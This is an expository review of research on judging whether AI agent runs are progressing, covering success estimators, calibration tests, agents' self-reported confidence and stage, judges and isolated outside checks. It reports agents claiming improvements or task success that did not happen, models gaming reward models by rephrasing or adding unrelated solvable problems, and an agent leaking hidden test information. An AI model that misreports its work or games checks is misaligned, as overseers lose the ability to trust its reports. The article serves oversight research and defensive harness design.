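The same step can look important or trivial depending on which solver continues after it. Suppose a step raises the agent's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20. If a solver makes K attempts and needs only one to succeed, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Who continues | Before the step | After the step | Change |
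|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, one attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues found that, for a small model, progress measured with the best of 4 attempts guided search better than progress measured with the best of 2 or 32. When they used a very strong solver's success probability as a training reward, the model learned only to rephrase the question. The strong solver could still answer the rephrased question, so the useless step received the full reward.

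An operator asking whether a run is stuck needs the chance of success for the agent that will continue the run. Among the network-repair agents, the share of states that ended in a repair ranged from 4 percent for the weakest to 52 percent for the strongest. An estimator trained on one of these two agents would give badly wrong estimates for the other. Replacing the model halfway through a run also changes the chance of success, even though no files change.

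Once the estimate of an agent's own chance of success is zero, it can't fall any further, so it can't show that an action made things worse. In one study, researchers used four continuations per state to score 102 actions by a mid-ranked agent, and 85 of the starting states had an estimate of 0. None of the 19 harmful actions they tested changed the estimate. Detecting that damage requires a measure of work remaining or a stronger solver.

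### Predicting the fraction completed

Many estimators, especially for robots, predict how much of a run is over. The label for step t of a run that takes T steps is t/T, which costs nothing to produce. But the label measures time. Over any H steps it rises by

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T

and this is the same everywhere in the run, as Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, point out. A robot that drops a cloth it was folding gets the same credit for those seconds as for a perfect fold.

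Suppose the coding agent repairs six tests by step 20. It spends the next 40 steps rewriting the parser, restores the old version, and repairs the other six tests by step 80. The files are identical at steps 20 and 60, but the labels are 0.25 and 0.75, so the detour counts as half the task. Without the detour, the run would have taken 40 steps, and the label for the same state would have been 0.50.

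The fraction has no useful meaning on a run that fails. An agent that uses all 100 of its steps without repairing anything still ends with the label 1.0. Leaving failed runs out of the training data doesn't solve this, because the estimator then learns to predict how far along a run is, assuming it will succeed. Its training data has no examples of dead ends, and its output can't indicate that success is unlikely.

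*ViVa* (2026) reports a variation for robots that labels each moment with the fraction of the run remaining, plus 1 if the run failed. Each label shows the outcome, but an average of labels can be ambiguous. The average label is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 halfway through a run with a 40 percent chance of failing, and it is also 0.9 one tenth of the way through a run that is sure to succeed.

Time labels can work when a task never looks the same at two different moments. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) describes a test that broke this condition by giving the same scenes different labels, and the trained monitor's predictions did not correlate with the labels.

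Better progress labels can go down as well as up. Zhao, Shi and colleagues replaced each frame's label with the average label of similar-looking frames from other recordings. In 150 recordings of a robot folding cloth, the new labels fell over roughly the next 1.7 seconds for 13.4 percent of frames. The researchers had no true measure of progress to check this against.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses human annotations instead. Annotators marked the stages of the task and errors such as a dropped object in 3,156 recordings of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles. The progress label rises through each stage and falls during an error, at most as fast as it was rising before. If progress stands at 0.40 and was rising by 0.002 per frame, an error of 50 frames takes it down to 0.30. The size of the fall is a convention, since a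 dropped bottle lowers the label as much as a clumsy grasp of the same length. Every recording also ends in success, so these labels can teach a model to recognise setbacks but not to estimate the chance of failure.

### Comparing the average estimate with the success rate

An estimate of success probability allows a simple test that a fraction completed does not. Let Y be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let qₜ be the probability of success given everything known at step t. By the law of total expectation,

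average of qₜ = average of (expected Y given what is known at step t) = average of Y

Over a large set of runs, the average of a calibrated estimate therefore equals the success rate at every checkpoint. Suppose 100 of 200 runs succeed, and two estimators give these averages:

| Step | Estimator P | Estimator Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 75 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

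Estimator P's estimates rise as runs go on, perhaps because it raises them after every passing test. If it were calibrated, chance would produce a gap with a standard error of at most 0.5/√200 ≈ 0.035, so the gap of 0.15 at step 50 is far too large to be due to chance. The rise also reveals the miscalibration before all the outcomes are known, because a calibrated estimator's averages at steps 25 and 50 should be equal.

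The test has to include runs that have already ended, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 100 of 200 runs will eventually succeed, and 40 have succeeded by step 50 with none failing, then 60 of the remaining 160 will succeed. Averaged over only those 160 runs, a calibrated estimate should fall from 0.50 to 60/160 = 0.375. Stopping runs with low estimates also distorts the average, because nobody learns how they would have ended.

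An estimator can pass this test even if it is too high for half the runs and equally too low for the rest. Repeating the test within groups of runs can reveal errors that cancel. For example, runs with estimates above 0.8 at step 25 should have the same average estimate at step 50 as they did at step 25. The groups must depend only on what was known at the earlier checkpoint, because runs picked for having succeeded will show rising estimates even if the estimator is accurate.

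In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) score the estimated chance of success at every step against the final outcome, for instance with the Brier score. They prove that the expected total score is best only if every estimate equals the true probability of success given the history so far.

A flat average does not mean that the estimate for each run should stay flat. A single discovery can take a run from 0.5 to 0.9, and a broken dependency can take it down to 0.2 ten steps later. There is a limit on the average amount of movement, though. If every run starts at q₀ and the estimates are calibrated,

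average sum of squared changes = q₀ × (1 − q₀)

This holds because the expected change is always zero, so the average squared change at each step equals the average increase in q². Over the whole task, these increases add up to the average of Y² minus q₀². Since Y is 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, which averages q₀, so the total is q₀ − q₀².

For q₀ = 0.5, the limit on the average sum of squared changes is 0.25. A run that goes from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.2 and finally 1 has a sum of 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.29, while one that climbs from 0.5 to 1 in five equal steps has a sum of 0.05. A calibrated estimator can produce both. But if the average over many runs is 0.40, the estimator is reacting to noise, even if its average estimate never drifts. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same equality to test whether people change their beliefs too much.

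### Learning the task instead of the run

An estimator can pass all these tests and still be useless for telling whether a particular run is stuck. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two software bugs that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one bug nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1, uses no information about the run itself. Yet it correctly ranks 81 of the 100 possible pairs of a successful and a failed run, ties on 18 and gets 1 wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50.

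The same thing happens on a large scale. In 80,036 coding runs by three older Llama models, a predictor that knew only how often the same model failed the same task had an AUROC of 0.945. Predictors that read the run did worse overall but had some success within tasks:

| Turns read | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
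| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20. In another collection, which covered 17 models, failures were harder to predict for more capable agents. The within-task AUROC there was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

A run can already have gone wrong even when the early signal is weak. In half of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the largest single drop in success probability came within about the first 28 percent of the run. An estimator may be unable to detect such a drop because the step that causes it often looks like ordinary exploration.

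A model's internal activations may not help predict whether an attempt will succeed. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, report that simple classifiers trained on an agent's activations predict failure from the first round. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar classifiers on coding runs. When they compared runs of the same task, the AUROC averaged 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The activations did reveal which software project the agent was working on and how long its history was. The two teams used different tasks, but the second result suggests that the early predictions in *Doomed from the Start* may reflect how difficult the task is.

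Run length misleads estimators in a similar way. Three simple measures of length predicted failure better than the activations did across all runs, but within a task they did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Testing a predictor at a fixed fraction of each run can also leak the run's final length, which isn't known until the run ends. One published predictor had an AUROC of 0.63 when tested a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 when tested after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much. The final length alone gave 0.61.

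### New tasks and agents trained to please the estimator

An estimator calibrated on one set of tasks can be unreliable on another. Liang and colleagues set an alarm threshold that would wrongly stop at most 5 percent of the successful runs in their calibration data. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped 1 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. On the newer SWE-bench Pro, with the same agent, it stopped 28 percent (40 of 144). The AUROC was similar on both benchmarks, so checking it would not have revealed that the threshold would fail.

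The agent can change too, especially when developers train it to raise the estimate. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which the estimate kept rising during training while the true success rate peaked and then fell. The estimator had learned from the original agent's runs, and training led the new agent into situations where the estimates were too high.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a cruder case in mathematics. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the models being trained earned the maximum reward of 1.0 from two of the scoring models. They attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the scoring models gave the whole answer full marks.

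The average-estimate test catches this if someone checks the true outcomes of fresh runs by the new agent, because the average estimate will far exceed the success rate. Repeated continuation is harder to fool because it counts actual successes, and it can also be used to check an agent's report that it is stuck. But it still depends on the final check of success. If the agent can pass that check by deleting the 12 tests, every continuation that deletes them counts as a success.

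## Asking the agent how far it has got

The simplest way to find out how a run is going is to ask the agent. This requires no earlier runs, trained estimator or copies of the state, and many systems already depend on the answer. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 agent frameworks. In 13 of them, whether the run continues normally depends on a signal from the model, such as a "done" message or a reply that calls no tool.

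An operator can ask the agent to estimate its chance of success or to say what stage the task has reached. The stage is a rough measure of the work remaining. Models make different mistakes on the two questions.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the work, it read the record of the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. The table gives the average estimates.

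| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The errors tend toward overestimation. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed attempts were 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30 percent.

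All three models fail the average-estimate test, because their averages fell by 20, 20 and 41 points between the first and third checkpoints instead of staying level. With 100 runs, chance would produce a change with a standard error of at most 5 points. (The checkpoints depend on each run's final length, which could cause some drift, but the estimates at 25 percent were already 31 to 65 points too high.)

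Claude's average estimate fell past the true success rate somewhere between the second and third checkpoints, so someone who checked only at that moment would have found it correct on average. But the drop had little to do with how the run was going. The estimate fell in 97 percent of runs, by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed. An operator who stopped runs after a sharp drop would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failing ones.

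Another experiment found drift in the opposite direction. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved and slowly on tasks they later failed, so their estimates separated the two groups better at first, then worse once confidence had also risen on the failures. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

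The two experiments used different models, tasks and wordings of the question. They also differed in which agent was asked, since Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy that read the record. Any of these differences could explain why stated confidence drifted in opposite directions, so an operator can't know whether a particular agent's stated confidence will rise or fall during a run without testing that agent.

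### Telling successes from failures

A steady bias would be easy to correct if the estimates ranked the runs well, but in the SWE-bench Pro experiment they barely did. The AUROC after the work was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, where 0.5 is chance. The estimates made before any work were slightly better, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although the second agent had less information. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. Halfway through, the figures were 0.51, 0.64 and 0.52.

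Stated confidence can predict success much better on other tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on research questions that require long web searches. The agents' stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60, and the agents gave themselves a 77 percent chance of success when 31 percent of the runs succeeded.

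Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results midway through runs to changes of direction. On one set of questions, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87 percent of runs, and averaged 8.5 switches per run. An agent's confidence at step 10 may therefore refer to a line of search that it drops at step 12. Changes of direction would also explain why three models did better halfway through command-line tasks, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78. Agents switch less often in those tasks because their earlier commands have already changed the files. However, these figures compare runs across easy and hard tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect task difficulty.

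### Asking for faults instead of confirmation

The wording of the question also affects the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues repeated the final review with a prompt that told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. One change that failed had added a missing field to a list of fields to fetch from a book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer found the change plausible and gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the output, and gave it a 25 percent chance.

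Asking for faults lowered the average estimate for all three models, which reduced their overconfidence. But subtracting a fixed number from every estimate could do the same without adding any information. To tell whether asking for faults added information, one has to compare how far the estimates fell for good changes and for bad ones.

| Model | Average estimate | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | AUROC |
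|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% → 61% | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% → 62% | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% → 47% | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

GPT's estimates fell almost equally on both, so the new prompt lowered its confidence without helping it tell successful runs from failed ones. Fitting a simple correction curve to GPT's ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But the corrected estimates have an AUROC of 0.58, so they do little more than repeat the overall success rate of 35 percent for every run.

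For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failed attempts than for successful ones, as they would if the drop reflected real information. This evidence is suggestive at best, since differences this large could arise by chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The bug-hunting reviews also took 23 steps on average instead of 13 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the change in approach.

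### Comparing the reported stage with the real one

An agent's report of what stage a task has reached is easier to score than a probability, because there is a correct answer at every moment. Wang and colleagues used τ²-bench, a test in which an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as a broken phone data connection. They told the agent to end each message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act but nothing changed yet, something changed but task unfinished, or complete.

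To find the true stage, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. They looked at the agent's label only after doing this. They counted the task as complete if it passed the benchmark's own checks and, for tasks that end with a transfer to a human, the agent had made the transfer. They could not tell from the state whether an agent had gathered enough information, so they accepted either of the first two labels before the first change to the environment.

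Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four of them hardly ever gave a label, and the other seven gave one at least 93 percent of the time. The table shows how often the label was correct for five of those seven.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, formatting stripped | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
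| GPT-6 Astra, formatting stripped | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always labelled their stage correctly at the start of a task and usually did at the end, but they were almost always wrong in between. These mid-task mistakes mostly understated progress. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong labels put the agent at a stage before its first change, and the rest marked the task complete too early. The mistakes also clustered within conversations. In two thirds of GPT-5.5's conversations with at least two mid-task labels, every one was wrong.

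GPT-6 Astra shows the reverse pattern. It wrapped every reply in a data format that the scoring program could not read, so its official score was zero throughout. Once Wang and colleagues removed the wrapping, all 726 of its mid-task labels were correct, but it recognised completion less than half the time. All of its wrong labels after completion named an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 was similar, with 94.7 percent correct mid-task and 63.6 percent after completion. The models ran with different reasoning settings, and some with a different simulated customer, so the table can't show that the pattern comes from the models being newer.

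Because of the formatting problem, a harness that used a strict parser to read the label would have received nothing usable from the model that most reliably identified that it was mid-task.

### A testbed with scripted checkpoints

In a natural conversation, nobody controls when the agent has to report. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 invented scenarios about scheduling and customer support. In one, the user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The model receives a fixed script that stops at a certain point, such as just after the meeting has been moved, and has to write the next message. The script determines the correct label before the model answers.

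Each scenario has five such points. The model should report at four of them: while it waits for information, when it is ready to act, after the first of two steps, and at the end. At the remaining point, it should call a tool and give no label. Scoring distinguishes a wrong label from a missing one, a badly formed one, and a tool call in place of a report.

Most models were again least accurate in the middle. Qwen3.5-122B reported correctly 83.5 percent of the time while waiting and 66.2 percent at the end, but never at the two points in between. Averaged over the first three points, six of the seven models scored 29 to 89 points lower than at the end. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 4 points, which could be due to chance. The study's 50,400 scored positions all come from the same 12 scenarios, so its effective sample is much smaller.

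Here the model failed differently, most often by leaving out the label or going straight on to the next tool call. Wrong labels did not exceed 14 percent at any point. An operator watching for reports would have seen none while the agent kept working.

Several changes that should have helped did not close the gap:

- Telling the model the true stage could account for at most a sixth of the gap in the six models that had one.
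- Asking for the same fixed word every time, so that the model did not have to know the stage, left compliance unchanged or made it worse.
- A reminder at the end of the prompt improved overall compliance by at most 9.3 points. It led to fewer missing labels, but about as many tool calls in place of reports.
- Turning on reasoning changed the score before completion by between −12.5 and +7.5 points in the four models where the researchers could verify the setting.

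Since the gap remained when the model already had the answer, not knowing the stage can't be the main cause in StageIF.

Reports could also change when the task had not progressed. When one of two steps was done, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it. The second step was still undone, but across nine models the share of responses that wrongly labelled the task "complete" rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. In a follow-up that tested the two changes separately, each raised the share. The labels seem to depend partly on whether the model has anything left to do, which is different from whether the user's task is finished.

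Asking again corrected only some of these errors. When a model had left out the label, a separate question about the stage got the correct answer 98 percent of the time, but the true stage was the same in all of those cases, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100 percent. When a model had wrongly reported completion, it repeated that answer to the separate question in all 820 cases. Removing the earlier label from the history before asking raised the share of correct answers to at most 0.6 percent.

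### Multiplying confidence over the steps

Some methods ask the agent for its confidence at every step and multiply the answers to get a score for the whole run. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability 0.9 whatever happened before, a ten-step run succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Real steps are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that calibrated estimates at every step don't guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole run. Suppose a run has ten steps and each step goes wrong in one run out of ten, so a stated confidence of 0.9 at every step is calibrated. If the errors all fall in the same runs, 90 percent of runs succeed, but if every run has exactly one error, none do.

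Multiplication also makes the score depend on the number of steps. An agent that answers 0.9 at every step, whatever has happened, gets 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.015 after 40. If failed runs tend to be longer, which is common when an agent stops as soon as it succeeds, this score will usually rank successful runs above failed ones.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested for this with GPT-5.1 on household tasks in a text-based game (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and copies of real websites (REAL). Matsnev replaced either the stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1, or the whole score with 1 divided by the number of steps. These are the AUROCs for the simplest of three prompting methods, on 100 tasks of each kind.

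| Score for the run | ALFWorld | WebShop | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidences, multiplied | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Random numbers, multiplied | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence at the last step | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

On ALFWorld, random numbers match the agent's AUROC of 0.91 and the run's length beats it, so that score is not good evidence of self-knowledge. On WebShop, the last stated confidence predicts the outcome much better than run length, so it seems to carry information there. On REAL, none of these measures predicts the outcome. Anyone who reports a score built up over many steps should therefore also report the score for run length alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports a similar result for four other models, whose stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

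Matsnev's definition of the product includes taking the *T*-th root for a run of *T* steps, which should remove almost all of the effect of length. For random numbers, the average result would be 0.39 after 10 steps and 0.37 after 50. On ALFWorld, where 57.5 percent of the runs succeeded, scores near 0.37 would have a calibration error of about 0.2. But the reported error is 0.565, which is what scores close to zero would give, so the figures appear to come from a plain product, without the root. The warning about length therefore applies to plain products, and a method that takes the root needs to be tested separately.

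### Three explanations

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer anchors on work that looks plausible. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the second agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success because the exact name of an internal option would be hard to find. After seeing a tidy change that used some name for the option, it estimated 82 percent, but the change failed. The bug-hunting results for Gemini and Claude fit this account. The mid-run estimates fit it less well, since they fell as the work accumulated. The prompts before, during and after the work also differed, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing the work from the effect of changing the prompt.

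Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own, and the ratings were overconfident in every combination. Models may also hardly use the work when they state a number. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that models that read images and text barely changed their stated confidence when the researchers replaced, removed or contradicted the reasoning behind the answer.

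When reporting their stage, the models may have understood the task but misread the labels. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion on the 18 occasions after it had transferred a customer to a human, or on the 42 occasions when the repair was done but the customer had not yet confirmed it. On the remaining 75 occasions, which came after a confirmation, it was right 65 times. It may have taken "complete" to mean that the customer's problem was solved, which is sensible but not what the instructions meant. Similarly, an agent about to try a second repair might call itself "ready to act". The labels alone can't show whether a model misread them or misunderstood the task. Plain factual questions, such as whether any setting has changed, would help to distinguish the two.

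The third explanation is that a model cannot access its own internal state, even if that state contains signs of trouble. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three small coding models. In all nine combinations of model and task type, the best classifier predicted success better than the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. For one model on database tasks, the classifier's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the probabilities.

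This shows that the activations contain information that those probabilities miss, but not that the models fail to report it, because Mammen and colleagues did not ask them for their confidence. They also ran each task only once, so the classifiers may have learned which tasks are hard, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found with classifiers on other coding runs. The SWE-bench Pro experiment can't show whether models fail to report what their activations contain either, because the second agent had only the text of the run, not the first agent's activations.

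Even with perfect access to its own state, the coding agent would not know about a fault in a date library it has never opened.

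## Checking the agent's account against outside evidence

An operator can have a second model read the transcript, which records the agent's messages, its actions and their outputs. This is enough only if the transcript contains the evidence of success. If the task is to write a web page with certain features, the second model can check the page for them. But the transcript may not contain the number of signups, which is the evidence needed when the task is to get more people to sign up.

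### One agent, three evaluators

Park and Choi kept the agent, its tools and its task fixed and changed only how their system decided whether to keep the agent's work. The agent edited the signup pages of a small web application to attract more signups. Each run had six cycles, and the agent proposed one change in each. The system deployed accepted changes and restored the last accepted version after a rejection.

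The true measure came from a simulator that the agent could not access. The simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up, based on whether the pages had a clear signup button, how large they were, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. Using the same visitors within a run removed random variation.

Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

- The self-report evaluator accepted any change that the agent made and gave reasons for.
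- The judge was a stronger model that read the complete files, the change, the agent's summary and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions could reduce signups.
- The outside check accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

Each evaluator had three runs, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but 56 percent of its changes brought none. That share was the same for each evaluator, 10 out of 18, so the evaluators differed only in which changes they let through. Signups averaged 33.3 at the start.

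| Evaluator | Changes without a gain that it accepted | Improvements it rejected | Best signups reached | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside check | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent lost 19 percent of the best result it had reached by accepting every claim. In one run, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104, mostly by removing steps and adding a clear button. The next three, which included a customer testimonial, each lowered signups, to 91 by the end of the run, though they looked just as sensible.

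The judge wrongly accepted a new banner with a list of benefits, which reduced signups by 23. It also suspected broken links in two rewrites and rejected them, though they would have added 15 and 16 signups. It could see all four properties that mattered but not how visitors responded to them, so reading the files more carefully would not have been enough.

One of the agent's "mistakes" is debatable. It decided against removing an email verification step, which would have added 7 signups, because the extra signups would be unverified. A real business might agree, but the simulator counts all signups equally, so an outside check may also be measuring only a proxy.

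The outside check used the same simulator to accept changes and to score them, so it has zero errors by definition. Only the other two evaluators' errors are informative.

### Where the gap disappeared

Park and Choi repeated the comparison on a task with five written requirements, such as an email field, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. Anyone could check these by reading the files, and the judge made no errors, so a second model was enough for this task. The self-report evaluator still accepted every cycle, including the half that achieved nothing.

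They also tried an outside check that told the agent only whether the check had accepted the change, not the number of signups. These runs ended with an average of 110.0 signups, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. There could still be a moderate difference, since there were only three runs of each kind and individual results ranged from 92 to 130. But an operator may lose little by withholding the score, which makes it harder for the agent to work out how to exploit the measure.

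All of this comes from a small pilot by two independent researchers that used one agent model and one open-ended task. Park and Choi chose how strongly each property affected signups, so the size of the gap depends on their choices. Real signups would also arrive late and vary by chance.

Park and Choi also changed their definition of false progress after planning the study. Under the original definition, an accepted change counted as false progress only if signups stayed exactly the same. All three evaluators score zero by that definition, because every bad change they accepted reduced signups. The new definition also includes losses, which is more sensible, and Park and Choi report both results.

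### Judges that miss evidence in front of them

A judge can also fail even when the transcript contains useful evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five older models could tell successful customer-service runs from those in which the agent had wrongly claimed success. The transcripts included the results of tool calls, but the best AUROC was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise it. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages.

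A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. When each method could flag 10 percent of runs, the classifier caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 percent. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. The classifier could help an operator choose which runs to check properly.

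Newer judges may do better, and some tasks are easier to judge. Park and Choi cite EvilGenie, a 2025 test in which a model reading transcripts was highly effective at spotting cheating on coding tasks. This kind of cheating, such as writing code that returns a fixed answer, is visible in what the agent wrote.

Advani also found that false success made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result on their own phone. An independent check may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only setting with one and differed from the others in many ways.

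### Tool calls that succeed and records that are wrong

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. ThinkingBox, a test environment for agents, catches this by comparing the records after the run with those a correct run would leave. It accepts any series of tool calls that produces the right records. A model judges only the wording, such as whether the agent warned that the room was not guaranteed.

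Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, analysed 121,680 attempts by 12 models at ThinkingBox's 507 business tasks. Of these attempts, 79,853 failed. In 67 percent of the failures, the agent had made a call that changes records, finished normally and received no explicit error from its last tool call. Even if every successful attempt also met those conditions, only about 44 percent of the attempts that met them would have succeeded.

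The conditions cover only the last tool call, so a careful reader could have caught many of these failures by looking at earlier errors. Across 14 models, an average of 80 percent of failures involved an earlier error or failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. Another 10 percent had no such warning, because the agent successfully changed a record but chose the wrong record or the wrong value. A judge would have to know the right one to notice the mistake.

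### Setting up an outside check

For the coding agent with 12 failing tests, the operator could set up a check in five steps.

1. **Choose the state to read.** The harness runs the project's original tests on a fresh copy of the code, including those that already passed. Checking only the 12 would miss damage elsewhere. In ThinkingBox, 43 percent of failed attempts left an unwanted extra change.
2. **Keep the check out of the agent's reach.** The agent must not be able to edit the tests, the program that runs them or the stored results. If some tests are secret, it must not be able to read them either.
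3. **Keep the best state so far.** The harness saves a copy of the code whenever the result improves on the previous best.
4. **Log by appending.** The harness adds each result to a log and never overwrites an old one, so a later summary cannot hide a setback.
5. **Compare with the starting point.** The harness runs the same check before the agent's first step, and compares each result with that one and with the best so far.

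Suppose an agent starts with 12 failing tests, and the number of those still failing after each round is 7, 4, 6 and then 5. The agent can truthfully report that its last round fixed a test, but the version from two rounds earlier was better. If the final version also breaks nine tests that used to pass, the project has 14 failing tests, two more than at the start.

The harness can save the best state and still let the agent continue from a worse one for a limited number of rounds. A rule that accepts only improvements would have undone the first module conversion, and it would also reject useful tidying that leaves the score unchanged.

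Isolation needs testing. Park and Choi put the simulator on a separate network, stored a secret string there, and confirmed before each run that their control program could fetch the string and the agent could not. This precaution is reasonable with current models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

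An agent should check a change before taking actions that depend on it. The method in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) holds a change in a staging area and stops further work until the system has confirmed the result. If the process ends after saving the change but before saving the confirmation, the next process also stops. This happened in all 90 tests of that case, although the saved state was correct. The unnecessary stop delays the work but does no damage. *StateM* (2026) describes a record that lists the effects an agent declared, attempted and achieved, alongside the effects found by reading the state again.

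The check itself can fail without any visible error. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes an agent that trailed another by 13 points on airline tasks. The lower-scoring agent often ended its conversations in a way that never started the grading program, so only about half of its runs were graded and the rest counted as failures. Grading the remaining runs closed the gap. A harness should therefore record "not checked" separately from "failed" and report how many runs it checked.

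### Work with no ready check

Research is harder to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI avoided this problem by testing models on a question that people had already answered. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (computing on specialised chips) to invent a training method for language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

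GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training slower. Comparing scores after similar training times cut the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

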